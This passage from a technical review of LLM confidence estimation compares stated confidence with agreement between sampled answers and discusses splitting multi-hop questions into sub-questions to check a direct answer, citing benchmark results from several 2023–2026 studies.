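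The mathematics figures depend heavily on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems that counts for a third of the average. On AIME, a single stated confidence has an AUROC of only 0.664, while agreement between two samples reaches 0.826. These numbers are very noisy. gpt-oss-20b solves about 96% of the problems, so its AUROC depends on two or three wrong answers. On the two larger mathematics sets alone, the combined score from two samples averages 0.816 and stated confidence from eight averages 0.812. On those sets, the combined score is about as good as eight stated confidences, rather than clearly better, but it needs a quarter as many samples.

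Law is the other exception. Stated confidence ranks answers poorly, scoring 0.574 with one sample and 0.594 with eight, while agreement rises from 0.614 with two samples to 0.668 with eight. The models also do worst on law, answering 47% of the questions correctly. With eight samples, agreement is also slightly better than stated confidence in physics and engineering.

The combined score from two samples beats the better single signal from eight samples on 14 of the 17 tasks. It falls short on AIME, law and GPQA Diamond (a set of very hard science questions), by at most 0.014.

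More samples can also improve the answers themselves. By K = 8, majority voting raised accuracy by about two percentage points in each group. Majority voting over two samples can't raise accuracy, because they either agree or tie, and Del and colleagues broke ties at random.

### Why two samples are coarse and what stated confidence adds

With two samples, the agreement share is either 1 or 0.5. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats each extra sample as one yes/no observation of whether the model repeats its first answer. Suppose a model would repeat its answer to one question 90% of the time and its answer to another 60% of the time. One extra sample for each ranks the two questions correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and incorrectly with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. They tie in the remaining 58% of cases. The paper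 pools these observations over many questions and uses them to recalibrate another score, so that no single question needs many samples.

Stated confidence breaks ties between answers with the same level of agreement. If two samples agree and their average stated confidence is c, the combined score is 0.5 + 0.5c. If they disagree and the chosen answer has a stated confidence of c, the score is 0.25 + 0.5c. Disagreement lowers the score as much as a 50-point drop in stated confidence. As long as the model never states a confidence below 50%, every answer on which the samples agree ranks above every answer on which they don't.

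This may explain why Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC from almost any weighting of the two signals, with a drop only when they removed one signal entirely. For example, if all stated confidences lie between 80% and 100%, every weight on agreement above about 0.29 gives exactly the same ranking at K = 2.

The combination helps most when the two signals are least correlated, which is in mathematics and at small K. Some of the low correlation at K = 2 must be noise, since a score with only two possible values can't track anything closely. Noise is only part of the explanation, because at K = 8 the combination still improves on stated confidence by 0.070 in mathematics and about 0.04 elsewhere. The signals can differ because a model may state 95% confidence in every run while giving different answers, or give the same answer but report doubt every time.

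### When repetition lowers confidence too far

Wang and Zhang also tested asking for stated confidence repeatedly, taking five samples from each of four models: two Qwen3 models without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. On three sets of open questions, repetition raised the average AUROC of ordinary stated confidence from 0.722 to 0.808 and cut the ECE from 0.235 to 0.121. On HotpotQA, the multi-hop set of the three, the AUROC rose from 0.761 to 0.840.

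Repeated sampling made calibration worse in some cases where the model was nearly always right. GPT-5-mini answered 95.6% of the CoQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.010 with one run but 0.108 with five. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent samples lowered the scores too much. For example, if five samples each state 95% confidence but one of them gives a different answer, a method that counts that sample as zero support for the main answer lowers the score to 0.76, even though the model is right about 95% of the time on such questions.

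This explanation works only if their averaging lowers the score when samples disagree. Averaging only the matching samples, as Del and colleagues did, would leave the score at 0.95. The repeated stated confidence in this evaluation therefore probably already reflects some agreement between samples, which would help explain why it did so well.

Repetition mostly hurt calibration. GPT-5-mini's AUROC on CoQA rose from 0.682 to 0.727 with the ordinary prompt, so recalibrating on questions with known answers should recover most of the loss. But with a prompt that asks for probabilities over several candidate answers, the AUROC fell from 0.803 to 0.727. Only about 28 of the 500 answers were wrong in each case, so this drop may be due to chance.

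Adding a second signal to agreement doesn't always help. One method in the evaluation, BSDetector, gives agreement a weight of 0.7 and adds the model's verdict on its own answer (correct, incorrect or not sure). Its average AUROC on the open questions was 0.776, no better than several scores based on agreement alone. DiNCo reached 0.817. It averages agreement with the model's stated confidence, which it scales down when rival answers also get high confidence. BSDetector may have gained so little because a verdict with only three possible values can break few ties.

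### Training a model to state what sampling would show

Stated confidence takes only one run, but it is a poor substitute for sampling ten answers when the model hasn't been trained to state its confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that such stated confidence is better at predicting whether a model will decline a question than whether its answer is right.

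Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train this ability into Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli drew ten samples for each of 2,000 training questions and converted the number of correct samples into a target confidence, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten. Because the targets are based on correctness rather than agreement, computing them requires an answer key, and ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5% even though their agreement share is 1.

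Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This filter also removed nearly all the low targets, leaving 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%. The model could fit these by always stating 95%. After training, its AUROC was 0.509 and its accuracy had fallen from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

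Cacioli then ran an unregistered version on all 2,000 questions. Of these, 963 had ten correct samples, 729 had no correct samples and only 308 fell in between. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model, trained on the same answers with the targets shuffled, scored 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practice with the format.

The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it gave 95% and 22.3% of those it gave 5%, so it was badly calibrated at both ends. Its score is in effect a yes/no signal that flags 77% of wrong answers and accepts 78% of correct ones. Its accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points below the original model's, and its AUROC was only 0.616 on MMLU, a multiple-choice set absent from training. Because the experiment used one model and one training run, its clearest lesson is that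 a model can't learn to report low confidence without examples of it in the training data.

Cacioli compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. That figure comes from counting correct samples, which a user can't do without the answer key, so it is little evidence of how well agreement among the samples would have worked.

*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence in an answer based on how often that answer appears among its samples. The method adjusts this frequency to match accuracy on questions with known answers, then teaches the model to attach one of five phrases to its answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

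Newer work applies such training to reasoning models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) takes its training targets from a calibrated probe instead of samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training still helps when users sample several answers, usually four, and average the stated confidence of those that give the most common answer. ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones.

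### Why studies disagree about stated confidence

Some studies find that stated confidence beats agreement, and others find the reverse. The table compares the AUROC of the two methods in three of these studies. In the agreement column, Wang and Zhang's figures use semantic entropy, and Hobelsberger and colleagues' figures use the average similarity between pairs of answers.

| Study and questions | Stated, one sample | Stated, five samples | Agreement, five samples |
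|---|---|---|---|
| Del and colleagues, mathematics | 0.713 | 0.797 | 0.761 |
| Del and colleagues, science | 0.738 | 0.779 | 0.732 |
| Del and colleagues, humanities | 0.685 | 0.723 | 0.693 |
| Wang and Zhang, open questions | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| Wang and Zhang, multiple choice | 0.758 | 0.809 | 0.692 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.793 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.758 |

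Studies disagree partly because they use different numbers of samples. On Wang and Zhang's open questions, agreement among five samples does better than one stated confidence but worse than five. Agreement also gains on stated confidence when both use more samples. In the results of Del and colleagues, going from two samples to eight shrinks agreement's deficit from 0.092 to 0.028 in science and from 0.071 to 0.013 in the humanities. Agreement might overtake stated confidence with more samples, but their pool of ten is too small to test this. Lyu and colleagues used 40 samples and found agreement ahead of stated confidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

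Studies also average stated confidence differently. Hobelsberger and colleagues add up the stated confidences of the samples that gave the most common answer, then divide by the sum of stated confidences over all samples. If every sample states the same confidence, the result equals the share of samples that gave that answer. On GSM8K, where their model nearly always stated close to 100%, the AUROC rose from 0.548 with one sample to between 0.736 and 0.775 with five, and most of that improvement probably came from agreement between samples.

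Model type seems to matter most. On GSM8K, a single stated confidence did much worse for Hobelsberger and colleagues' small Llama model, which does no extended reasoning, than for Del and colleagues' three reasoning models, where it averaged 0.687. Wang and Zhang found a similar split within one study. A single stated confidence ranked answers worse than semantic entropy on all three open question sets for both Qwen3 models, but better on two of the three for GPT-5-mini. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) likewise found that on questions with images, stated confidence was competitive only for the strongest of four models.

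Reasoning may also make agreement a weaker signal of confidence. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort, using the same number of tokens for each. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement predicted correctness markedly less well with long reasoning, while stated confidence still predicted it well. A likely reason, given in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), is that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so fewer of them show up as disagreement.

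**The prompt** has a smaller effect. Del and colleagues compared three ways of asking for confidence alongside the answer, and the average AUROC varied by 0.04 in mathematics and by about 0.01 in the other groups. The simplest request did best in mathematics and science. Having the model judge its finished reasoning in a separate pass took more computation and brought little or no gain. Wang and Zhang gained more by asking for several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1, which raised the single-run AUROC on open questions from 0.722 to 0.771. A better prompt can reverse the result of a close comparison, but it is unlikely to make stated confidence useful for a model that nearly always states the same number.

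Subject and question format also matter. On law questions, agreement between sampled answers works better than stated confidence for all three models that Del and colleagues tested. In Wang and Zhang's results, stated confidence works better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because wrong answers can spread across only a few options. But subject can't explain the contrast on GSM8K, where the questions come from the same set and only the models and methods differ.

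Some reported disagreements may be noise. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. Both differences were well within the margins of error.

### Spending a small budget

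Before choosing a score, it is worth asking the model a few dozen questions with known answers and looking at the confidences it states. If nearly all of them are the same, stated confidence adds little and the budget should go to agreement. Otherwise, the results support the following rule:

1. With one run, ask for the answer and a confidence in the same response.
2. With two runs, use the same prompt twice and average the agreement share with the stated confidence. Equal weights are fine.
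3. Pay for three to eight runs if better answers are also worth the cost, or if the questions are mathematical. Going from two samples to eight raised the combined AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 elsewhere.

Users who need probabilities still have to recalibrate the combined score.

The evidence for stopping at two samples comes from three mid-sized open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and mostly from multiple-choice questions. I expect the rule to carry over to stronger reasoning models, but Del and colleagues did not test those models or open multi-hop questions. Stated confidence ranked last in another comparison on MuSiQue, a set of open multi-hop questions.

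## Writing the sub-questions and answering them

Repeated sampling can show that a model is unsure of an answer, but it doesn't show which hop caused the trouble. A decomposition can. It is a set of sub-questions whose answers together determine the answer to the original question. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, used the three stages that later methods share: split the question, answer the parts and combine the answers. They trained a separate model for each stage, whereas a current model can do all of it from prompts:

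1. Write the sub-questions. Each should need a single fact or a simple inference, and should make sense to someone who hasn't seen the original question. Where a sub-question needs an earlier answer, put in a placeholder, as in "In what year did work begin on [answer 1]?"
2. Draw the dependency graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one sub-question to another shows that the second needs the answer to the first. Leave out indirect needs. If sub-question 3 uses only answer 2, it gets no arrow from sub-question 1, even if sub-question 2 does.
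3. Answer the sub-questions in the order the arrows allow, writing each answer into the placeholders that need it. Sub-questions that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.
4. Assemble the final answer. In a simple chain, the last sub-answer is already the final answer. Otherwise, give the model the original question with all the sub-questions and sub-answers, and tell it to rely on them.

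For example, a question in *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) asks for a political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The party's age in 1968 must equal the number of three-member committees that seven candidates can form.

| | Sub-question | Needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who wrote *Candida*? | – | Bernard Shaw |
| 2 | What is the country of citizenship of [answer 1]? | 1 | Ireland |
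| 3 | How many different three-member committees can seven candidates form? | – | 35 |
| 4 | Which political party in [answer 2] began [answer 3] years before 1968? | 2, 3 | Fine Gael |

Sub-questions 1 and 3 can run at once. Sub-question 4 gives the final answer, so this decomposition needs no separate assembly.

The models that Gu and colleagues tested chose the right answer to the full question only about 60% of the time when they had to answer directly, even if they had got all four sub-questions right. Reasoning step by step added 21.9 percentage points in these cases, but nothing when three of the four sub-answers were wrong. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) finds that on two-hop questions in several languages, prompting with explicit sub-questions works substantially better than asking the model to think step by step, even when some of the sub-answers are wrong.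 One explanation it offers is that the model's own reasoning may divide the problem in the wrong places.

Giving the assembly step the full sentences that contain the sub-answers helps more than giving it the sub-answers alone. Perez and colleagues measured the overlap between their system's answers and the reference answers on HotpotQA. The score was 77.0 without sub-questions, 77.8 with short sub-answers and 80.1 with full sentences. Sub-questions without answers did not improve the score (76.9).

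Systems that look up documents can also assemble the answer from all the retrieved text. According to *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025), pooling the text limits the damage from a bad sub-answer but adds irrelevant material. For a confidence check, using only the sub-answers also lets a reader trace the final answer back to them.

### One call or separate calls

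The model can write and answer all the sub-questions in a single call, with the original question and everything written so far in its context. Alternatively, it can answer each sub-question in a separate call that contains only that sub-question, with earlier answers filled in.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues compared the two in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They tested whether the written reasoning determined the answer. In one test, the user's message said that one of the wrong options was probably correct. In another, the researchers planted a mistake in one step, let the model redo the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed.

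| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | Answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions in one call | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

The middle row shows a risk of using sub-questions as a check. When everything is in one call, the sub-answers look like independent evidence, but a hint in the original question swayed the result more than it swayed ordinary reasoning. The same could happen without a hint. If the tunnel question makes 2002 the model's most likely answer, a model that can see the question may name a tunnel on which work began in 2002. The direct answer and the one built from sub-answers would then agree, but this would be very little evidence that they were right. A call that asks only for the second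 longest road tunnel doesn't involve a date, so the model has no year to match.

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls still lost 9.2 points, probably because the calls that write the sub-questions and assemble the answer can see the suggestion. A chain whose last sub-answer is the final answer doesn't need the assembly call.

Answering the sub-questions in isolation lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with a single call. One reason is that some sub-questions made no sense alone, and the model sometimes repeated them in the same form after getting no answer. The prompt included an instruction meant to prevent this, which told the model not to write phrases such as "the teacher" without saying which teacher. It also allowed the model to answer "Unknown" when context was missing.

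Isolation removes useful context as well as misleading context. Bernard Shaw held both British and Irish citizenship. A model that sees only sub-question 2 could reasonably answer "the United Kingdom", and sub-question 4 would then have the wrong country. The model would not make that mistake if it also saw the four Irish parties among the answer options. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested whether the model would echo the opinions of users who described themselves. The model disagreed with the user in 14.7% of answers with separate calls and 5.2% with a single call. They suspect that the sub-questions had failed to pass on the user's views, so they don't count the higher rate as better reasoning.

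The best recent evidence for isolation comes from much smaller models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained networks from scratch to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One network read the full record of the calculation so far, while the other read only the current sub-problem and passed back its answer. Both were nearly perfect on new calculations with records no longer than those in training. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the longest in training, the first network's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the second's stayed at 99.3%. On records more than five times as long, the first scored 9.7% and the second 76.4%.

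Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts. A network given the full record can learn to copy a number that happens to match the answer in training, instead of computing it. They also prove a more general result. Suppose a rule that uses the full record fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits it using only the current sub-problem. Then the shorter rule must fail on at least one training sub-problem when that sub-problem appears alone. Otherwise it would also fit the data using only the current sub-problem, and every rule that does so is longer. This explains how extra context can do harm. But the second network was trained with isolated sub-problems throughout, so the comparison is little evidence of how much isolation helps a large model when it is used only in the prompt.

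*Reasoning Shift* (2026) tests large models on a problem by itself, alongside an unrelated problem, or after a long passage of Shakespeare, and reports that the extra context shortens their reasoning. Putting many sub-questions in a single call might have the same effect, although the extra context is at least relevant.

Separate calls also take more computation. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of splitting tasks with GPT-4o-mini. On HotpotQA, the model scored 62.1 when it planned and answered in one call, 63.0 with separate calls in a fixed sequence, and 65.2 with separate calls that followed a dependency graph. The graph version used roughly four times as many tokens as the single-call methods, and on competition mathematics it did slightly worse than the single call (48.0 against 49.4). The separate calls still included the original question,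 so these results show the effect of splitting the work rather than of isolating the sub-questions.

To check an answer, it is better to answer the sub-questions in separate calls that leave out the original question, because the check is only useful if the sub-answers don't depend on the direct answer. If the only aim is a correct answer, a single call takes less compute and was more accurate in the experiment that provides the main evidence on prompted models. That experiment used one model from 2023, and the loss of accuracy from separate calls may be smaller now if newer models more reliably write sub-questions that make sense on their own.

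### When the question is ambiguous

Consider the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" It has at least three defensible answers.

| Founding members | Capitals | Northernmost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six countries of the 1950s | Today's | Berlin, 52.5° N | Germany |
| The same six | Those of the 1950s | Amsterdam, 52.4° N | Netherlands |
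| The twelve of the Maastricht Treaty | Today's | Copenhagen, 55.7° N | Denmark |

The six countries that founded the European Coal and Steel Community were Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. West Germany's capital was then Bonn, at 50.7° N. In 1992, twelve countries, including Denmark, signed the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union under that name.

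One natural way to split the question is to ask which countries founded the EU, what the capital of each is, and how far north each capital lies. The full list of sub-questions can't be written in advance because the number of later ones depends on the first answer. The first sub-answer shows whether the model used six countries or twelve, but the choice of reading is harder to see in the second step. In a separate call, "What is the capital of Germany?" will almost certainly return Berlin, so the reading that leads to the Netherlands is lost unless the sub-question mentions a date. The person or model writing the sub-questions can thus choose a reading unintentionally.

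If the direct answer is Denmark and the sub-questions lead to Germany, both answers are correct, each under a different reading of the question, though the disagreement looks like an error. To check for this, the questioner can spell out each reading in full, for instance by asking which of the six countries that founded the European Coal and Steel Community has the northernmost capital today, and get both a direct answer and one from sub-questions. If the two answers agree under every reading, the original question was ambiguous, and the user should say which meaning they intended. If they still disagree, the model is probably missing a fact.

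Ignorance can produce the same split as ambiguity. Berlin is less than 20 kilometers further north than Amsterdam, so a model that doesn't know their latitudes well could answer "Germany" once and "Netherlands" the next time, even if it takes the question to be about today's capitals both times. The sub-answers help distinguish the two causes because they include the capitals and latitudes the model used. Repeated samples of the final answer contain only the country names, which may be part of the reason Cole and colleagues could barely identify ambiguous questions from such samples.

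### How well models write decompositions

In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) tested nine models on the 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set, which comes with reference decompositions. The models also received paragraphs containing the necessary facts, mixed with irrelevant paragraphs. In the easiest task, they supplied the sub-questions and answers, and the model only had to draw the arrows. In the next, the model also had to answer the supplied sub-questions. In the hardest, it had to write the whole decomposition.

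For the hardest task, a reference sub-question counts as recovered if the model wrote one with a similar enough meaning, judged by comparing embeddings. A dependency counts as recovered if the model recovered both its sub-questions and connected them by a path of arrows. The table also gives F1 scores for the arrows in the easiest task and for the sub-answers in the middle one, where F1 measures word overlap with the reference.

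| Model | Arrows (F1) | Sub-answers (F1) | Sub-questions recovered | Dependencies recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.797 | 0.386 | 0.688 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.809 | 0.504 | 0.735 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.963 | 0.465 | 0.801 | 0.567 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.899 | 0.625 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.992 | 0.674 | 0.861 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.985 | 0.419 | 0.863 | 0.705 |
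| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.992 | 0.579 | 0.878 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5 | 0.986 | 0.468 | 0.934 | 0.809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.994 | 0.697 | 0.960 | 0.890 |

Most of the models draw arrows very well when they have the right sub-questions, so writing the sub-questions is the harder part. How well a model draws arrows is also a poor guide to how well it answers sub-questions. Qwen3-32B draws better arrows than Llama-3.1-70B but gives worse sub-answers. Wording may explain some of that difference, since a correct answer loses points if it is in a long sentence. This could also explain GPT-5's low score.

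Longer questions are harder for every model in the breakdown by number of hops.

| Dependencies recovered | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.780 | 0.480 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.820 | 0.638 | 0.478 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.920 | 0.882 | 0.814 |

The shape of the graph matters too. On another question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama-3.1-70B recovered 97.6% of the dependencies in comparisons that need only one fact about each of two things, but 30.8% when each side needed its own chain of two facts. The European Union question is of the harder type because it needs a chain from country to capital to latitude for every founding member.

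These figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a decomposition is unusable. A question can have several valid decompositions, but the scores measure only similarity to the reference. The scores also depend on how similar two sub-questions must be to count as a match. The average share of sub-questions recovered is 0.836 at the chosen threshold, 0.913 at a looser one and 0.504 at a much stricter one. The ranking of the models hardly changes when the researchers use a different embedding model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are more than a year old, and the best current models probably do better.

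It is less clear how much the final answer improves when a stronger model writes the sub-questions. On competition mathematics, *Select-Then-Decompose* reports larger gains from using a bigger model to answer the sub-questions than to write them. If the goal is to check a particular model's answer, a different model can write the sub-questions, but the original model should answer them. Otherwise, a disagreement may only reflect differences in the two models' knowledge.

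### Missing steps, shortcuts, wrong links and wrong sub-answers

Missing steps are the most common fault for five of the nine models that Liu, Fu and Wu tested. They affect 34.7% of Llama-3.1-70B's decompositions but only 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On four-hop questions, Llama-3.1-70B writes about one step too few on average. A missing step usually leaves two hops inside one sub-question, so the model has to connect them on its own and the user can't see which hop failed.

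A shortcut is an arrow that skips a needed step. In the *Candida* example, a shortcut would run from the author straight to the party, skipping the country. The graph would still look connected, but the last sub-question would contain Shaw's name where it needs "Ireland". When the models only had to draw arrows, Llama-3.1-70B made this mistake on 19.2% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.3%.

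Other wrong links have a missing or reversed arrow, so a sub-question lacks the answer it needs. Reversed arrows appeared in questions about family relations. Links are also difficult to get right where two chains merge. Among three-hop questions, Qwen3-32B recovered 69% of the dependencies in simple chains but 48% where two chains merged, though it found the same share of sub-questions in both cases.

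The prompt can also cause wrong links. Its sample graph had no arrow to the final question, and the two smallest models copied this pattern. About 47% of their graphs had disconnected parts. When the sample used neutral placeholder names and included an arrow to the final question, the rate fell to 1.3% for Qwen3-8B and 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Models still answer some sub-questions wrongly even when the decomposition is perfect. When models were given the reference sub-questions, the most common fault for eight of the nine was a wrong answer backed by the wrong paragraph, at rates from 18.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 40.7% for Qwen3-8B. These errors can carry over into later steps. Gu and colleagues found that models answering directly got the fourth step wrong 28.3% of the time when they had the correct earlier answers and 33.0% when they had to use their own, so most errors at that step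 arose at the step itself rather than from earlier wrong answers.

Some sub-answers are wrong because the sub-question is ambiguous or incomplete. Perez and colleagues' system was asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson was older. It looked up when Terry Richardson was born, found an English footballer born in 1999, and concluded that Morton was older. The question probably referred to the photographer Terry Richardson, who was born in 1965, five years before Morton. For a question about sales of one Roald Dahl story, the system wrote the sub-question "How many copies of Roald Dahl's?" and returned the sales of all his books.

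The assembly step can fail too. In an example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the model was asked when to watch out for vampires. With both kinds of call, it correctly answered a sub-question by saying that vampires don't exist, then rejected the option that gave this answer.

### Rejecting a bad decomposition

Rewrite a decomposition before using it if any of these is true:

- A reader who sees only one of the sub-questions, with its placeholders filled in, can't tell which person, place or thing it is about.
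- A sub-question needs two separate facts.
- A condition in the original question, such as "second longest" or "founding", has disappeared.
- A sub-question contains a fact that comes from neither the original question nor an earlier answer. Asking when work began on the Yamate Tunnel is premature if no sub-question has established that it is the right tunnel.
- Correct answers to all the sub-questions would still leave the final answer open.
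- A word has two plausible meanings and the sub-questions don't specify one.
- An arrow connects two sub-questions although the second makes no direct use of the first one's answer, or a placeholder has no arrow leading to it.
- The arrows form a loop, or a sub-question has no path to the final answer.
- A sub-question comes back as "Unknown", or its answers vary widely between samples. The model may not know the fact, but Perez and colleagues point out that low confidence in a sub-answer can also be a sign of a badly formed question.

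Software can find loops, dead ends and unmatched placeholders, but a graph can pass these tests and still be wrong. Judging by the figures from Liu, Fu and Wu, automatic checks of this kind rejected only about one in six of the faulty graphs that Llama-3.1-70B generated. To check the other items, a person or another model call has to compare the sub-questions with the original question. That call should leave out the direct answer, since the model might otherwise favor sub-questions that lead to it.

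## Checking a direct answer against one built from sub-answers

With sub-questions in hand, a user can check a direct answer in four steps:

1. Ask the original question directly and save the answer. This is the answer to be checked.
2. Get a second answer through the sub-questions, without showing the model the first one.
3. Decide whether the two answers mean the same.
4. Accept the direct answer if they match. If they differ, withhold it or look it up.

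The method gives a yes/no score for the direct answer. The answer built from sub-answers serves only as a comparison and shouldn't replace the direct answer, because when the two differ, both are often wrong.

*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) gives an example of what the check can add to repeated sampling. Asked who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to, the model Cogito v2.1 answered "Clark Gable", her co-star. When the question was split in two, it named Vivien Leigh and then both of her husbands, including Laurence Olivier, the reference answer. If the original wording suggests Gable, repeating the question may well produce "Gable" again, whereas the sub-question about whom Vivien Leigh married doesn't mention the film.

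The value of the check depends on two rates from the first section: r, the share of wrong answers it flags, and s, the share of correct answers it accepts. If the model gets a fraction a of its direct answers right, then

accuracy of accepted answers = a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)(1 − r))

GPT-5.1 answers 54% of MuSiQue questions correctly. The check accepts about 84% of its correct answers (s) and flags about 58% of its wrong ones (r). It therefore keeps 65% of all answers, and about 70% of those are correct. Bad sub-questions lower s by leading the model away from a correct direct answer. Mistakes that both routes share lower r. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) points out that, in models that read charts, a consistent misreading passes any test that only checks whether the answer stays the same.

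### An early version for questions about images

Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024), in *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, developed the check for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. One such model, InternVL-1.5, wrote about four to six sub-questions for each question, and the model being checked answered them using the picture. The model being checked and a small text-only language model, which did not receive the picture, then each worked out an answer to the original question from the sub-answers.

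A second reasoner is used because the first may just repeat its earlier answer. In one example, a sub-answer from the vision model correctly identified the birds in a photo as geese, but the model still gave its original wrong answer. The text model reached a different conclusion from the same sub-answers, which exposed the error.

If both reasoners match the direct answer, or both differ from it, the verdict is settled. If they split, InternVL writes more sub-questions and both reasoners try again:

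- If they now give the same verdict, it stands.
- If neither has changed its verdict, the text model's counts, because it can't be biased by the picture.
- If both have changed, the vision model's counts. Yang and colleagues reason that a biased model would change its mind only if the new sub-answers had overcome the bias, while the text model changes more easily because it has less information.

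They tested the method on six question sets and three models, and compared it with token probability, agreement across four paraphrases of the question, and other scores. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) averaged over the six sets. The first row is calculated from the models' accuracy.

| | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Idefics2 (8B) | InternVL-1.5 (25.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0.475 | 0.428 | 0.319 |
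| Token probability | 0.374 | 0.356 | 0.276 |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.343 | 0.364 | 0.320 |
| Vision model reasons | 0.367 | 0.308 | 0.268 |
| Text model reasons, two rounds | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.309 |
| Both reason, second round if they split | 0.314 | 0.305 | 0.291 |

For each model, some form of the check beats agreement across paraphrases, but the best form differs. LLaVA, the weakest model, does best when the text model reasons over the sub-answers. Idefics2 does best when both it and the text model do, and InternVL, the strongest, does best on its own. Yang and colleagues suggest that weak models can't reason well over their own sub-answers. That seems plausible, but three models are too few to establish a trend. A user choosing in advance would probably pick the version with both reasoners, because it beats the paraphrase method on all three models, though it loses to token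 probability on InternVL.

With a yes/no score, the Brier score is the share of questions on which the verdict is wrong, because it either accepts a wrong answer or flags a correct one. The paper's other measure, effective reliability, gives +1 for accepting a correct answer, −1 for accepting a wrong one and 0 for withholding. For a yes/no score, it equals accuracy minus the Brier score, so it ranks the methods in the same order and adds no independent evidence.

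The result for InternVL depends almost entirely on MathVista, a question set that tests mathematical reasoning about figures. On that set, using the model's own reasoning gives a Brier score of 0.238, better than paraphrases (0.529) and token probability (0.365). Its average over the other five sets is 0.274, barely better than paraphrases (0.278) and worse than token probability (0.258).

The baselines had some advantages too. Yang and colleagues used questions with known answers to choose cut-offs for token probability and paraphrase agreement, while their own method has no cut-off. Their method was also slower, taking 6.9 seconds per question on one set, compared with 4.8 for paraphrasing and 0.2 for a direct answer. Writing the first sub-questions took 4 of the 6.9 seconds, but several models can share the same sub-questions. The second round was necessary for 37% of questions on that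 set and 25% on another.

### What sub-questions do for small and large models

Madhwal and colleagues studied the check on text questions and call their method disagreement-based abstention. They tested nine models, without giving them documents to consult, on 1,433 multi-hop questions from six sets. They had removed questions that were ambiguous or whose answers were likely to change over time. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke each question into sub-questions, and the researchers checked every decomposition by hand.

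Each model answered every question directly, then with all the sub-questions in one call, and then with each sub-question in a separate call. The table gives averages over the six sets, counting each set equally.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with one call | Change with separate calls | Direct and one-call answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 | 23% |
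| Mistral-7B | 21.8% | +10.1 | +5.5 | 24% |
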